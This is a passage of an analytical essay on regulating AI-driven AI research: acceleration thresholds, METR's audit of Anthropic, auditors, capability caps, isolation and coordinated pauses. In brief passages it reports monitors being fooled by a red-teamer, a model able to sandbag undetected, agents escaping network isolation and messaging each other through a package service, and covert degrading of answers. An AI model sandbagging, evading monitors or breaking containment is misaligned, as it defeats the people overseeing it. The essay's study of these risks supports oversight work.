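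METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of newer evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. It recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, and indicators that would show a change sooner.

The missing answer may not have changed the result, but a reader of the public report could not have known it was missing. METR had access to non-public material. It also prepared an updated review to match corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so the audit apparently led to a better report. But METR published its findings in May, about three months after the report came out.

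### Did Anthropic reach a twofold acceleration?

In April 2026, Anthropic saw its models' capability scores rising faster but did not attribute this to AI. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a third-party summary, lists four reasons. Anthropic had traced the gains to particular advances by human researchers and confirmed this in interviews. Early claims that AI had made large research breakthroughs had not held up when investigated. The fourfold increase in productivity it observed was well below what would be needed to double progress. And a finished model's scores reflect the work that went into building it, not what the model will contribute.

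The first two reasons are good evidence about the models Anthropic had already built. The last one limits the value of the whole measurement. A model that is speeding up research now will affect the scores only when its successor is ready, so a company that waits for those scores learns about the acceleration one generation late.

Cotra explains why a fourfold gain in productivity might not be enough to double the growth of overall capabilities, which depends on both better methods and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the growth and compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double. If methods used to supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

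Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find, and researchers working faster use up the easy ones sooner. Cotra therefore estimates that the productivity gain needed by now is about tenfold, though she considers much higher or lower values plausible.

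On this reasoning, Anthropic was right in April that a fourfold gain probably fell short of the threshold. In informal polls in October, staff reported a gain of about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's figure of 10, though the match may be a coincidence. If a fourfold gain suggested that Anthropic had not reached the threshold, a gain near tenfold would suggest that it had.

Anthropic's August report put the factor below 2, but the private version was less firm about this than the public one. According to Brinsa, the private version described its central estimate as more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

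The exact wording matters because the rule depends on one number. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97, but reasonable changes in method move that estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, so it is too uncertain to distinguish from the threshold of 2. If the true factor were exactly 2 and errors were equally likely in both directions, an estimate would fall below the threshold half the time.

People could also disagree about the baseline. Anthropic's rule refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, while METR compared the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest sustained pace was 20% above that average, METR's main estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.6. A company could prevent most such disagreements by publishing the baseline period and method before measuring.

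A warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger, so METR could find it plausible that the July 15 models had crossed it and still agree that catastrophic risk was low. Cotra judged that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but METR's cautious wording seems better supported, at least for July, because the answer depends so much on the baseline.

Anthropic told investors in early November, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra. If METR's suspicion is right, Anthropic had crossed it more than three months earlier. Companies can be held legally liable for misleading investors in such filings, which may have made Anthropic more candid there than in its risk report.

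The threshold does not appear to have gained any time for oversight so far. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. The company was not slowing development broadly. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse of that model, but it doesn't stop staff from using it to build the next one.

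### Embedded auditors and regular reports

Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser, predicted in FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) that the automation of AI research would happen "almost entirely behind closed doors", and doubted that it would arrive as one recognisable event. On the day he published this, as he notes in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and chose to tell the public that early versions had helped its team improve the training of later ones.

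In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and their co-authors argue that governments should be able to find out for themselves. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The support of Pachocki and Clark doesn't commit their companies, but it suggests that some people there think the proposals are workable.

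The authors call for embedded auditors, who work inside frontier companies over a long period instead of arriving after a report is finished. They also want companies to report four kinds of information, which the table lists with the main weakness of each figure.

| What companies would report | What it could reveal | Why it isn't enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the research AI does | How close the company is to full automation | Heavy automation need not raise the pace |
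| The pace of AI progress | The acceleration factor, and so the time left | It doesn't show whether AI is the cause |
| How the company divides its research spending | Whether safety work gets a share of the new resources | Spending isn't the same as results |
| Whether and how AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions | Whether people still control the important choices | A person can approve a decision without understanding it |

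Together, the figures would help identify why progress had sped up. If spending on compute had stayed level while AI took over more of the research, AI would be the likely cause, but it might not be if compute had tripled. A legal duty to report spending would also fill a gap, since Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how it divided its compute.

The authors also propose ways to steer or limit the research, including a speed limit on capability growth. A government could not enforce such a limit without knowing how fast capabilities were growing, so reporting would have to come first.

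METR has already tried a small version of embedding. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempts almost immediately, and METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. An auditor could hardly have discovered these things by reading a risk report.

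Ball's own proposals rely less on government inspectors. He and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that rules should apply to companies based on their size and AI spending, rather than on how much compute a particular model used. Such rules would cover a model that never leaves the company. He proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that governments license private bodies to oversee developers. Companies that opted in would receive some protection from lawsuits.

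Private bodies could probably hire specialists and revise their standards faster than a ministry. But a company that wanted to keep its research secret could stay out, and several bodies might compete for customers by being lenient. The plan by Chan and his co-authors avoids this by making reports compulsory, but it has to wait for a law. The two approaches could be combined, with the law requiring companies to report and private auditors checking the figures.

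Import AI (2026) summarises a proposal called "radical optionality", under which governments would avoid overregulating now but quickly build the institutions and legal powers they might need later. Governments would gain powers to gather information, and companies would have to publish some of it. This would shorten *L* in the earlier formula before anyone knows whether stricter rules are necessary. Proponents think governments should accept high costs to keep their options open, which makes sense if failing to prepare would leave them years behind when stricter rules proved necessary.

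### What the law requires about internal use

Of the three jurisdictions, California goes furthest in regulating internal use. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), which took effect in January 2026, the largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of those risks every three months, unless they arrange another reasonable schedule. At *s* = 2, a developer would make as much progress between quarterly summaries as it previously made in six months.

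The law doesn't require a company to report how fast its models are improving or how much of its research AI does. It defines catastrophic risk by outcomes, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. A company whose progress tripled could have nothing to report if it judged that no such outcome had become materially more likely.

California's definition of a frontier model also depends on compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. If the state counts operations the way Kaplan does, its requirements for individual frontier models wouldn't apply to those models. Better training methods would widen this gap in coverage.

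New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and follows California's law closely, including on internal use. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. Both periods start only once the company knows about the incident, so neither would have helped OpenAI find the Medicare breach sooner.

The EU's AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the market. Its preamble says that the Act's duties should not apply to a model used only for a company's internal processes, as long as the model isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A model doing research on the next commercial model might count as essential to a product, but the text doesn't settle this.

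The Act does give the European Commission one early signal. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model meets, or will meet, the criterion for systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, so the notice can arrive before training is complete. The Commission then learns that a large model is coming, but not that an existing model is doing much of the work on it.

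### The White House Accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. On December 3, the White House announced that six of the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

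Under this schedule, the auditors' appointment comes 93 days after the signing, and the standards come 124 days after it. The EU took 63 months to get from a proposal to enforceable duties for general-purpose models. If the companies keep to the schedule, this will be one of the shortest lead times for outside oversight of AI.

The Accord's schedule is fast partly because it leaves out slow steps. The commitments are voluntary, so a company can miss a deadline without breaking a law. The auditors are also due a month before the January standards, so at first they may have no common criteria to audit against. They could use that month to learn how each company works, which took up much of METR's time at Anthropic. Whether the Accord helps with AI research automation depends on whether the standards cover internal use and give auditors access to data on the pace of research.

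### Confidential evidence

Some of the information that auditors need could help competitors speed up their own research if it became public. Publishing only the pace of research could also lead them to speed up if it convinced them that they were falling behind.

One answer is to let auditors see more than the public does. The terms of METR's work at Anthropic changed within weeks. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it could only redact the November assessment. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

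That tells readers how much they are taking on trust, but it doesn't let them check the conclusion. A second auditor with the same access could check it without making anything public, and so could a government body if the law let companies hand over the full evidence in confidence. But governments leak too, and a single office holding every frontier company's research secrets would be an attractive target for spies. Auditors could reduce that risk by examining the most sensitive data on the company's premises and taking away only their results.

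Voluntary disclosure still has value. thezvi was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports but came to appreciate how much alarming information the company revealed without having to. He assumed that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which an auditor with full access could test.

### Gaming the indicators

Once an indicator can trigger burdensome duties, a company has a reason to keep it low, and some of the proposed indicators would be easy to influence. For example, if Anthropic rated some borderline tasks at 3 instead of 4, the reported share of AI-led work would fall without any change in how people work. A company could also choose a period of fast progress as its baseline, or leave its best internal model out of the index.

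Investors create the opposite pressure, since a company about to sell shares may want its research to appear to be speeding up. The two pressures could lead the company to give different audiences different figures, so they don't reliably cancel out.

Companies would find it harder to manipulate several indicators than one. If the reported share of AI-led work fell while spending on AI agents doubled, an auditor could investigate the discrepancy. Governments could also fix the definitions and baseline in advance, and auditors could rate a random sample of tasks themselves. METR's discovery of the miscounted survey answer shows that access to the underlying data can expose even small errors. These measures would not catch a model that deliberately did badly on its tests, so auditors would need evidence from everyday use as well as test scores.

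### Finding enough auditors

METR needed about two and a half full-time people for its 78 days at Anthropic. Doing the same at all six companies in the Accord every quarter would take about 15 people. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) covers four kinds of threat. If each took that much work at all six companies, the total would be about 60 people.

Sixty people is more than the 36 in the EU's evaluation unit but far fewer than the thousands who work on frontier AI, so money should not be the main obstacle. Finding qualified people is harder, because auditors need to understand frontier research well enough to challenge the people doing it, and the companies want to hire the same people. Anthropic, for example, offered a job to a member of METR's team.

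Embedding auditors in companies would make better use of the people available, because an auditor who stays doesn't have to relearn a company's systems for every review. Auditors who stay too long may start to see things as the company does, a familiar problem in banking supervision, and rotating them regularly would bring back some of the learning time. Governments could pay for training now, before they agree on what auditors should enforce. But someone who starts training in January 2027 won't be ready for the Accord's first deadline, and six companies are looking for auditors in the same month.

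## Limits on how fast and how far AI may develop AI

An auditor can tell a government that the pace of AI progress has doubled, but a limit on development can slow that progress, either by lowering the acceleration factor *s* or by holding back the next model until oversight is ready. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and others, describes several such limits and also calls for embedded auditors.

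### A speed limit in points per year

Chan and his co-authors suggest limiting how fast capabilities grow. A regulator could set the limit in points per year on a capability index. If the limit were 14 points a year, a model that scored 7 points above its predecessor would use six months of the allowance. A company that finished the model after four months would have to wait two more before using it.

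The earlier example, with *D* = 48 and *L* = 30, shows how much time a cap could gain. If the old pace was 14 points a year, the capability is 56 points away.

| Pace of progress | *s* | Months until the capability arrives | Time margin in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year (cap at the old pace) | 1 | 48 | 18 |
| 21 points a year (looser cap) | 1.5 | 32 | 2 |
| 28 points a year (no cap) | 2 | 24 | −6 |

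If the cap starts today, the oversight would be ready in time under any cap up to 22.4 points a year. If the government takes a year to agree on the cap, and progress continues at 28 points a year in the meantime, developers will have covered half the distance to the capability and the oversight will need another 18 months. The cap could then be no higher than about 18.7 points a year. After an 18-month delay it could be no higher than 14, and after two years developers would already have reached the capability.

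The gain also depends on what the company must wait to do. If the cap applied only to public release, staff could use the finished model to build its successor while they waited, and development would hardly slow. To slow the loop, a cap has to cover internal use or training itself. A company can't know in advance exactly how many points a training run will add, but it can test saved copies during the run and stop when one reaches the limit.

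The limit also needs a rule for unused allowance. A company that gains nothing for two years and then 28 points at once has kept to an average of 14 points a year, but reviewers have to assess two years' worth of change in one model. Limiting the size of a single step would prevent that.

### Errors, gaming and unreleased models

Index scores are estimates. If each score is typically off by 2 points, and the errors are unrelated, the difference between two scores is typically off by about 2.8 points. A measured jump of 7 points could easily be a true jump of 4.2 or 9.8, which would use 3.6 or 8.4 months of allowance instead of 6. Measuring growth over a longer period reduces the effect of the error, but a company could exceed the limit for months before anyone could show it.

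The choice of method can matter even more. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumptions. A company accused of exceeding 1.5 times the old pace could probably find a defensible method that put it under that limit. The regulator would have to fix the method in advance, yet still replace tests once AI systems score near the maximum. A combined score can also hide a large jump in one skill, such as hacking, so dangerous skills would need separate limits.

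Companies usually want high test scores, but under a cap they would want low ones, which are easier to produce. A company could give the model less computing time for each answer or take away tools that its own staff use. Auditors could counter this by running the tests themselves with the best setup available inside the company. They would have more trouble with a model that deliberately underperforms. GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when OpenAI instructed it to.

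A cap that counts only released models would miss some of the most important ones. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach in July was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety measures. A single model's score also doesn't measure what many copies can do together. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and it sometimes uses larger setups for research than it offers the public.

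A cap would still have some use despite these problems. A crude one could catch a tripling of the pace, which is when oversight loses the most time, but it could not reliably distinguish 14 points a year from 17.

### Decisions that people have to make

On November 30, 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI could soon improve itself "without human direction". He called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). David Krueger, an AI researcher and founder of the nonprofit Evitable, told Fortune (2026) that it would be "insane" to give complete control to a system that isn't clearly aligned.

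A rule based on that principle could list the decisions that a person has to make, such as starting a large training run, changing what a model is trained to do, or letting staff use a new model. The company would record who made each decision, what evidence they used and how long they took, and an auditor could question those people about a sample of the decisions.

How much time human decisions add for oversight depends on how carefully people make them. Forethought estimates that training a new model takes about three months, or 13 weeks. Five decisions that each took a week of study would lengthen a round of development to 18 weeks and cut the pace by 28%, whereas approving all five in one afternoon would add almost no time.

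A review of fixed length sets a minimum time between generations, even as AI improves. Toby Ord's analysis of growth models implies that the pace then can't accelerate without limit. Each generation could still bring a larger jump than the last, so the rule would work better alongside a limit on the size of each jump.

OpenAI already sends some small decisions back to people. It generally requires staff who use its coding tool, Codex, to turn on a feature that flags risky actions and returns them to the user. But the flagging is automated, so people see only the actions that the software classifies as risky.

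### Isolated environments and the September pause

Chan and his co-authors also want AI research to take place in secure, isolated environments, such as networks with no connection to the internet. OpenAI had tried to isolate its training, but on September 20 an agent working on a search task found a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that about 12 minutes passed between the agent's first successful question and an alert, and three more before an employee responded. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and people shut it down roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

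OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It investigated the cause, added blocks in two independent layers, and decided not to resume training the model involved. OpenAI had also paused some training earlier that year. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The company disclosed that day that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest model planned for release, and that it was holding back its largest planned training run.

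A pause gives people time only for work they can finish before it ends, unless the company makes restarting depend on finishing the work instead of on a date. Eleven days was long enough to repair a network, but METR would need longer to review a risk report, and a government would need longer still to write a law.

After the pause, OpenAI trained its frontier models without live internet access. It now puts three barriers around them: a restricted workspace, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out. Their findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 23).

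These tests are a good way to check compliance, and an outside inspector could run them. But they show only what today's models can find. In the July breach, agents that were supposed to work separately used a service that stored software packages to leave messages for one another and to get online. People had built the service for a different purpose and may not have realized it gave agents a way to get online.

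Isolating a model limits the damage it can do more than it slows research, because AI can run experiments quickly inside a closed network. Isolation might add little directly to the time available for oversight, but it could prevent an accident before other oversight is ready.

### Safety requirements before the next step

Another proposal is to let development continue only after a company meets a safety requirement. On September 28, while its training was paused, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of AI capability can bring unplanned behaviour.

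OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. A model has to pass a review of its behaviour and safeguards before it moves to the next stage.

| Move | What OpenAI checks or adds first | What changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Research to staff use | Tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor, partly by replaying logs of coding work; filters against misuse | The model can reach the internet, internal messages, source code and company systems |
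| Staff use to release | More safety tests, automated attacks and a review of earlier alerts; outside testing for the most capable models | Many more people use the model, some of whom may try to make it cause harm |

Using a new model inside OpenAI matters more for AI research automation than releasing it, because internal use lets the model help with everyday work across the company. OpenAI regards the start of internal use as a large change in risk. An internal safety group may check the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process, but outside testing comes only before release.

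Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes compulsory government testing of the most advanced models, including before release. This would give the public a check that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill, but a model could already have helped build its successor by the time it is tested. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses out of public view.

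In principle, a safety requirement can gain more time than any fixed pause. If a company may not take a dangerous step until oversight is ready, the time margin can't fall below zero, whatever the value of *s*. In practice, someone has to recognise which step is dangerous and refuse to allow it. A company that judges its own safety case has a reason to accept a weak one when a rival is about to release a model.

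### The power to stop

In November, the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They include insufficient controls on training, containment and internal use before release, and a lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation with the AI Security Institute doesn't guarantee action when a company and the public authorities disagree about safety.

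The two gaps need to be closed together. If the government could halt only public release, a company could keep using the model for research. The government could only ask a company to comply with controls on internal use if it had no power to stop that use.

US politicians have proposed several versions of such a power. Stan reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced after the July breach, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system to slow down or shut down. A Senate bill would leave control of any shutdown with the companies, but another senator blocked it in September. In California, an order the governor signed on September 18 asks state officials to work towards a shutdown mechanism for frontier models and to test it regularly.

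Experts doubt that an off switch would be enough to stop a model already in wide use. Such a model can run in data centres around the world, set up so that no single failure takes it offline, and its developer may not control all of those data centres. Stopping research should be easier, since the developer runs most of it on systems it can track.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, covering all the company's research workloads, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene and also halts it if the system itself fails. Regular drills could test that claim. However, the 35 seconds don't include the time taken to reach the decision. If staff spent most of the two and a half hours in September working out what was happening, a faster switch would have saved little time. OpenAI has therefore also made jobs stop automatically when monitors detect that a model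 has reached the internet.

The power to stop adds no time for oversight until somebody uses it, and then it adds as much time as the stop lasts. Somebody also has to notice the problem first. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach, and an off switch would not have helped during that time.

### Banning some forms of self-improvement

Some people want stronger restrictions now. In September 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel (2026) repeated the demand on September 28 in *We must pressure AI companies*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. He was responding to a joint statement by heads of state, which he praised for recognising that companies can't manage the risks alone. He also warned governments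 not to shield companies from liability.

The demand leaves open which uses of AI count as recursive self-improvement and who decides when they are safe. A ban on self-improvement without human direction would change little today because nobody has achieved such self-improvement yet. For the same reason, it would be easier to agree on, but it might matter a great deal in a year or two.

A ban on all AI help would have a much larger effect. By METR's figures for Anthropic, development without AI would run at about 1.2 times the old pace instead of twice the old pace. In the earlier example, the capability would arrive after 40 months instead of 24, and the margin would rise from −6 months to 10. The gain would be larger if AI's contribution were about to grow. But companies would have to give up tools that their engineers use all day, so few would accept such a ban and many employees would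 be tempted to break it.

### Anthropic's limits and Howard's objection

In June 2026, Anthropic restricted how much its models would help other people build frontier models. The limits, described in the document published with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (quoted in Willison, 2026), applied to requests such as building the systems for a large training run or designing AI chips. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

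The limits were invisible. Anthropic would make Claude's answers less useful by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals or applying a small amount of extra training, rather than have Claude refuse the request or pass it to another model. Anthropic argued that this would avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms of service. Researchers were outraged, and the company backed down.

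Keeping the limits secret was a serious flaw. A user who got a poor answer could not tell whether Claude had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened it, and a legitimate safety researcher might have drawn false conclusions from the result. Outsiders could not easily have checked how often the limits applied to the wrong people.

In a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic said that slowing AI development would likely be a good thing if it could be done effectively. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected to Anthropic continuing to use its best model for its own frontier research while restricting others. He proposed that the company with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier AI work, but that everyone else should have access to it. Howard doesn't favour a slowdown himself, but he argued that a company calling for one should restrict itself first.

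The frontier could still advance under Howard's rule, though he said that "by definition" it would not. The leading company could make progress with people and older models, and a rival could use the top model to build a better one. The rule would then bind that rival instead. It would break the loop in which one company's best model builds that company's next one, and it would stop a leader from gaining an ever larger advantage, but the industry as a whole might slow only a little.

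Anthropic could reply that it spoke of slowing development *effectively*, and that one company stopping alone might achieve little. It could also say that a larger lead would let it slow down later without losing first place, but outsiders would have to trust it to use the lead that way. Howard's criticism is strongest on this point, because the June limits burdened others but not Anthropic's own research.

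### Where coding help ends

People often object to restrictions on self-improvement because no clear line separates it from ordinary coding help. A model contributes to its successor when it fixes a bug in training software, or when it writes a better office search tool that researchers use. Anthropic's filter could at least look for requests that were unusual among millions of customers, but such requests are common inside a frontier company, where a large share of the work contributes to frontier development.

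Regulators can avoid some of this problem by limiting quantities instead of purposes. Caps on capability growth or on the compute that research agents use don't depend on who wrote which line of code. Companies already track figures similar to agents' compute use. An OpenAI chart that Willison reproduces shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from about $150 in June 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. A dollar limit would weaken as prices fell, and a compute limit would weaken as models became more efficient, so either would need regular revision.

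The objection is stronger against a broad ban than against the other limits, because reviews before staff use a model, isolated training and a power to stop work all apply to a particular model or job, whatever its purpose.

### Safety research under the same limits

Safety researchers use the same models as everyone else, so limits can slow their work too. OpenAI's September pause covered testing as well as training. As Forethought notes, recursive self-improvement is dangerous partly because capabilities may advance faster *relative to* safety research and society's ability to respond. A limit that slows capabilities and safety research equally may therefore achieve less than it seems to.

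The formula *D/s* − *L/a*, from the section on review and testing, shows when a limit helps. Here *a* is the factor by which AI speeds up the safety work.

| | *s* | *a* | Time margin in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Limit that mainly slows capabilities | 1.5 | 1.25 | 8 |
| Limit that mainly slows safety work | 1.8 | 1 | −3 |

With the same *D* and *L* as before, the first limit doubles the margin even though it slows safety work somewhat, while the second turns a positive margin negative. A government could exempt safety research, but companies would have a reason to relabel other projects as safety work, and some techniques serve both safety and capabilities research. A safer exemption would let safety teams use strong models inside isolated environments and stop the company from using the results in a new training run until someone had reviewed them.

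### Rivals

A limit on one company may also help its competitors. If the leading company is four months ahead and stops completely, the frontier stands still for about four months, until the next company catches up, and then advances at that company's pace. However long the leader waits, the world gains little more time than the original lead. This is a good argument against relying on one company's restraint, though short pauses such as OpenAI's may still be worthwhile.

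One response is to apply the limit to every frontier company, but a badly designed cap could still favour the leader. If both could gain only 14 points a year, a rival 20 points behind could never catch up. A regulator could avoid this by letting followers improve freely until they reach the current frontier, since catching up doesn't create new capabilities. It does give more companies the same capabilities, so the other safety requirements would still have to apply.

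OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for frontier companies to act together and for governments to change the companies' incentives and help monitor them. The proposal could still be right even though OpenAI would benefit from rules that bind its rivals. National law has limited reach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, outside the UK's jurisdiction.

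## Coordinated slowdowns and how they could be verified

Rivals keep working while a company pauses, so the time gained depends on how far behind the nearest developer outside the pause is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in November that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

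The table applies these figures to the earlier example, where oversight is six months late at *s* = 2. It assumes that "a few months" means three and that work on oversight continues during the pause.

| Who pauses | Who catches up | Longest standstill | Time margin in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading US company | Other US companies | About 3 months | −3 |
| All US frontier companies | Chinese companies | 6–12 months | 0 to 6 |
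| US and Chinese companies | Developers further behind, or secret projects | As long as the agreement holds and nobody cheats | Depends on the length |

The standstill could last longer if followers rely on copying the leaders, or end sooner if they steal the leaders' work. A lead can also be used up only once. After a 12-month US pause, Chinese companies would have caught up, so a second US pause would gain almost nothing.

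Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model on its own by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it. Six weeks would be half of Anthropic's lead if it is three months ahead, but if a rival is already level, the delay would not stop the frontier from advancing.

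### Anthropic's offer and the employees' request

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It said it would expect to do so itself if systems existed to verify a slowdown and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably joined in. Anthropic did not promise this, and the conditions don't yet hold.

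In September, Amodei (2026) argued instead for "pacing" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that companies should continue training but take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and let outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" fits the June position, since nobody can verify a pause yet, but "undesirable" is harder to reconcile with wanting the option to pause.

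Employees of the frontier companies made a more modest request in July. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. Clark, who reprinted the statement in *Import AI 467*, put the number of signatories at about 1,337. They included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

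The signatories argued that society may need to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. According to Fortune, the tools for a coordinated slowdown would have to verify it and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Clark is not a neutral observer, because he co-founded Anthropic, and the signatures don't bind anyone's employer. Still, senior people at competing companies agreed that these tools are missing.

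### The terms of a joint pause

Anthropic says a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes, and each would need a way to check that the others were complying.

**Participants.** Amodei would start by placing evaluators inside every frontier company, then have companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and finally seek coordination with authoritarian governments. He warns that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the United States and China to lead a group of countries that limits both the size of training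 runs and the riskiest research. Their plan would gain far more time than a US pause, but the US and China would have to agree first, which is the hardest step.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggested using tests for dangerous capabilities as the trigger for a pause. If one developer's model failed, the others would pause too. This would make each company care about its rivals' safety, but also give it a reason not to test its own models too thoroughly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements.

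Pachocki would keep developers below each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. A fixed date is easier to check, but it can arrive before the safety work is done. If the milestone is vague, a company eager to restart can claim to have met it. An agreement could set a date for reviewing the evidence and end the pause only if the reviewers were satisfied.

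Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki didn't say who would judge whether a company had crossed a limit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. A freeze can protect whoever is ahead, so the leader shouldn't decide when it begins. Evaluators inside the companies could establish the facts, but only governments could enforce a ruling against another country.

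### Chips, data centres and large training runs

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. Inspectors could visit data centres and compare the number of chips with sales records and electricity use. Frontier AI's dependence on massive computing infrastructure also gives inspectors something large to look for, although Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes that dependence as a complication for monitoring.

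Establishing what the chips are doing is much harder. From outside, a data centre running a model for customers looks much like one training a new model. Anthropic considers training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos, partly because they use general-purpose equipment. Companies also have an incentive to cheat, because one that secretly continued development could take the lead.

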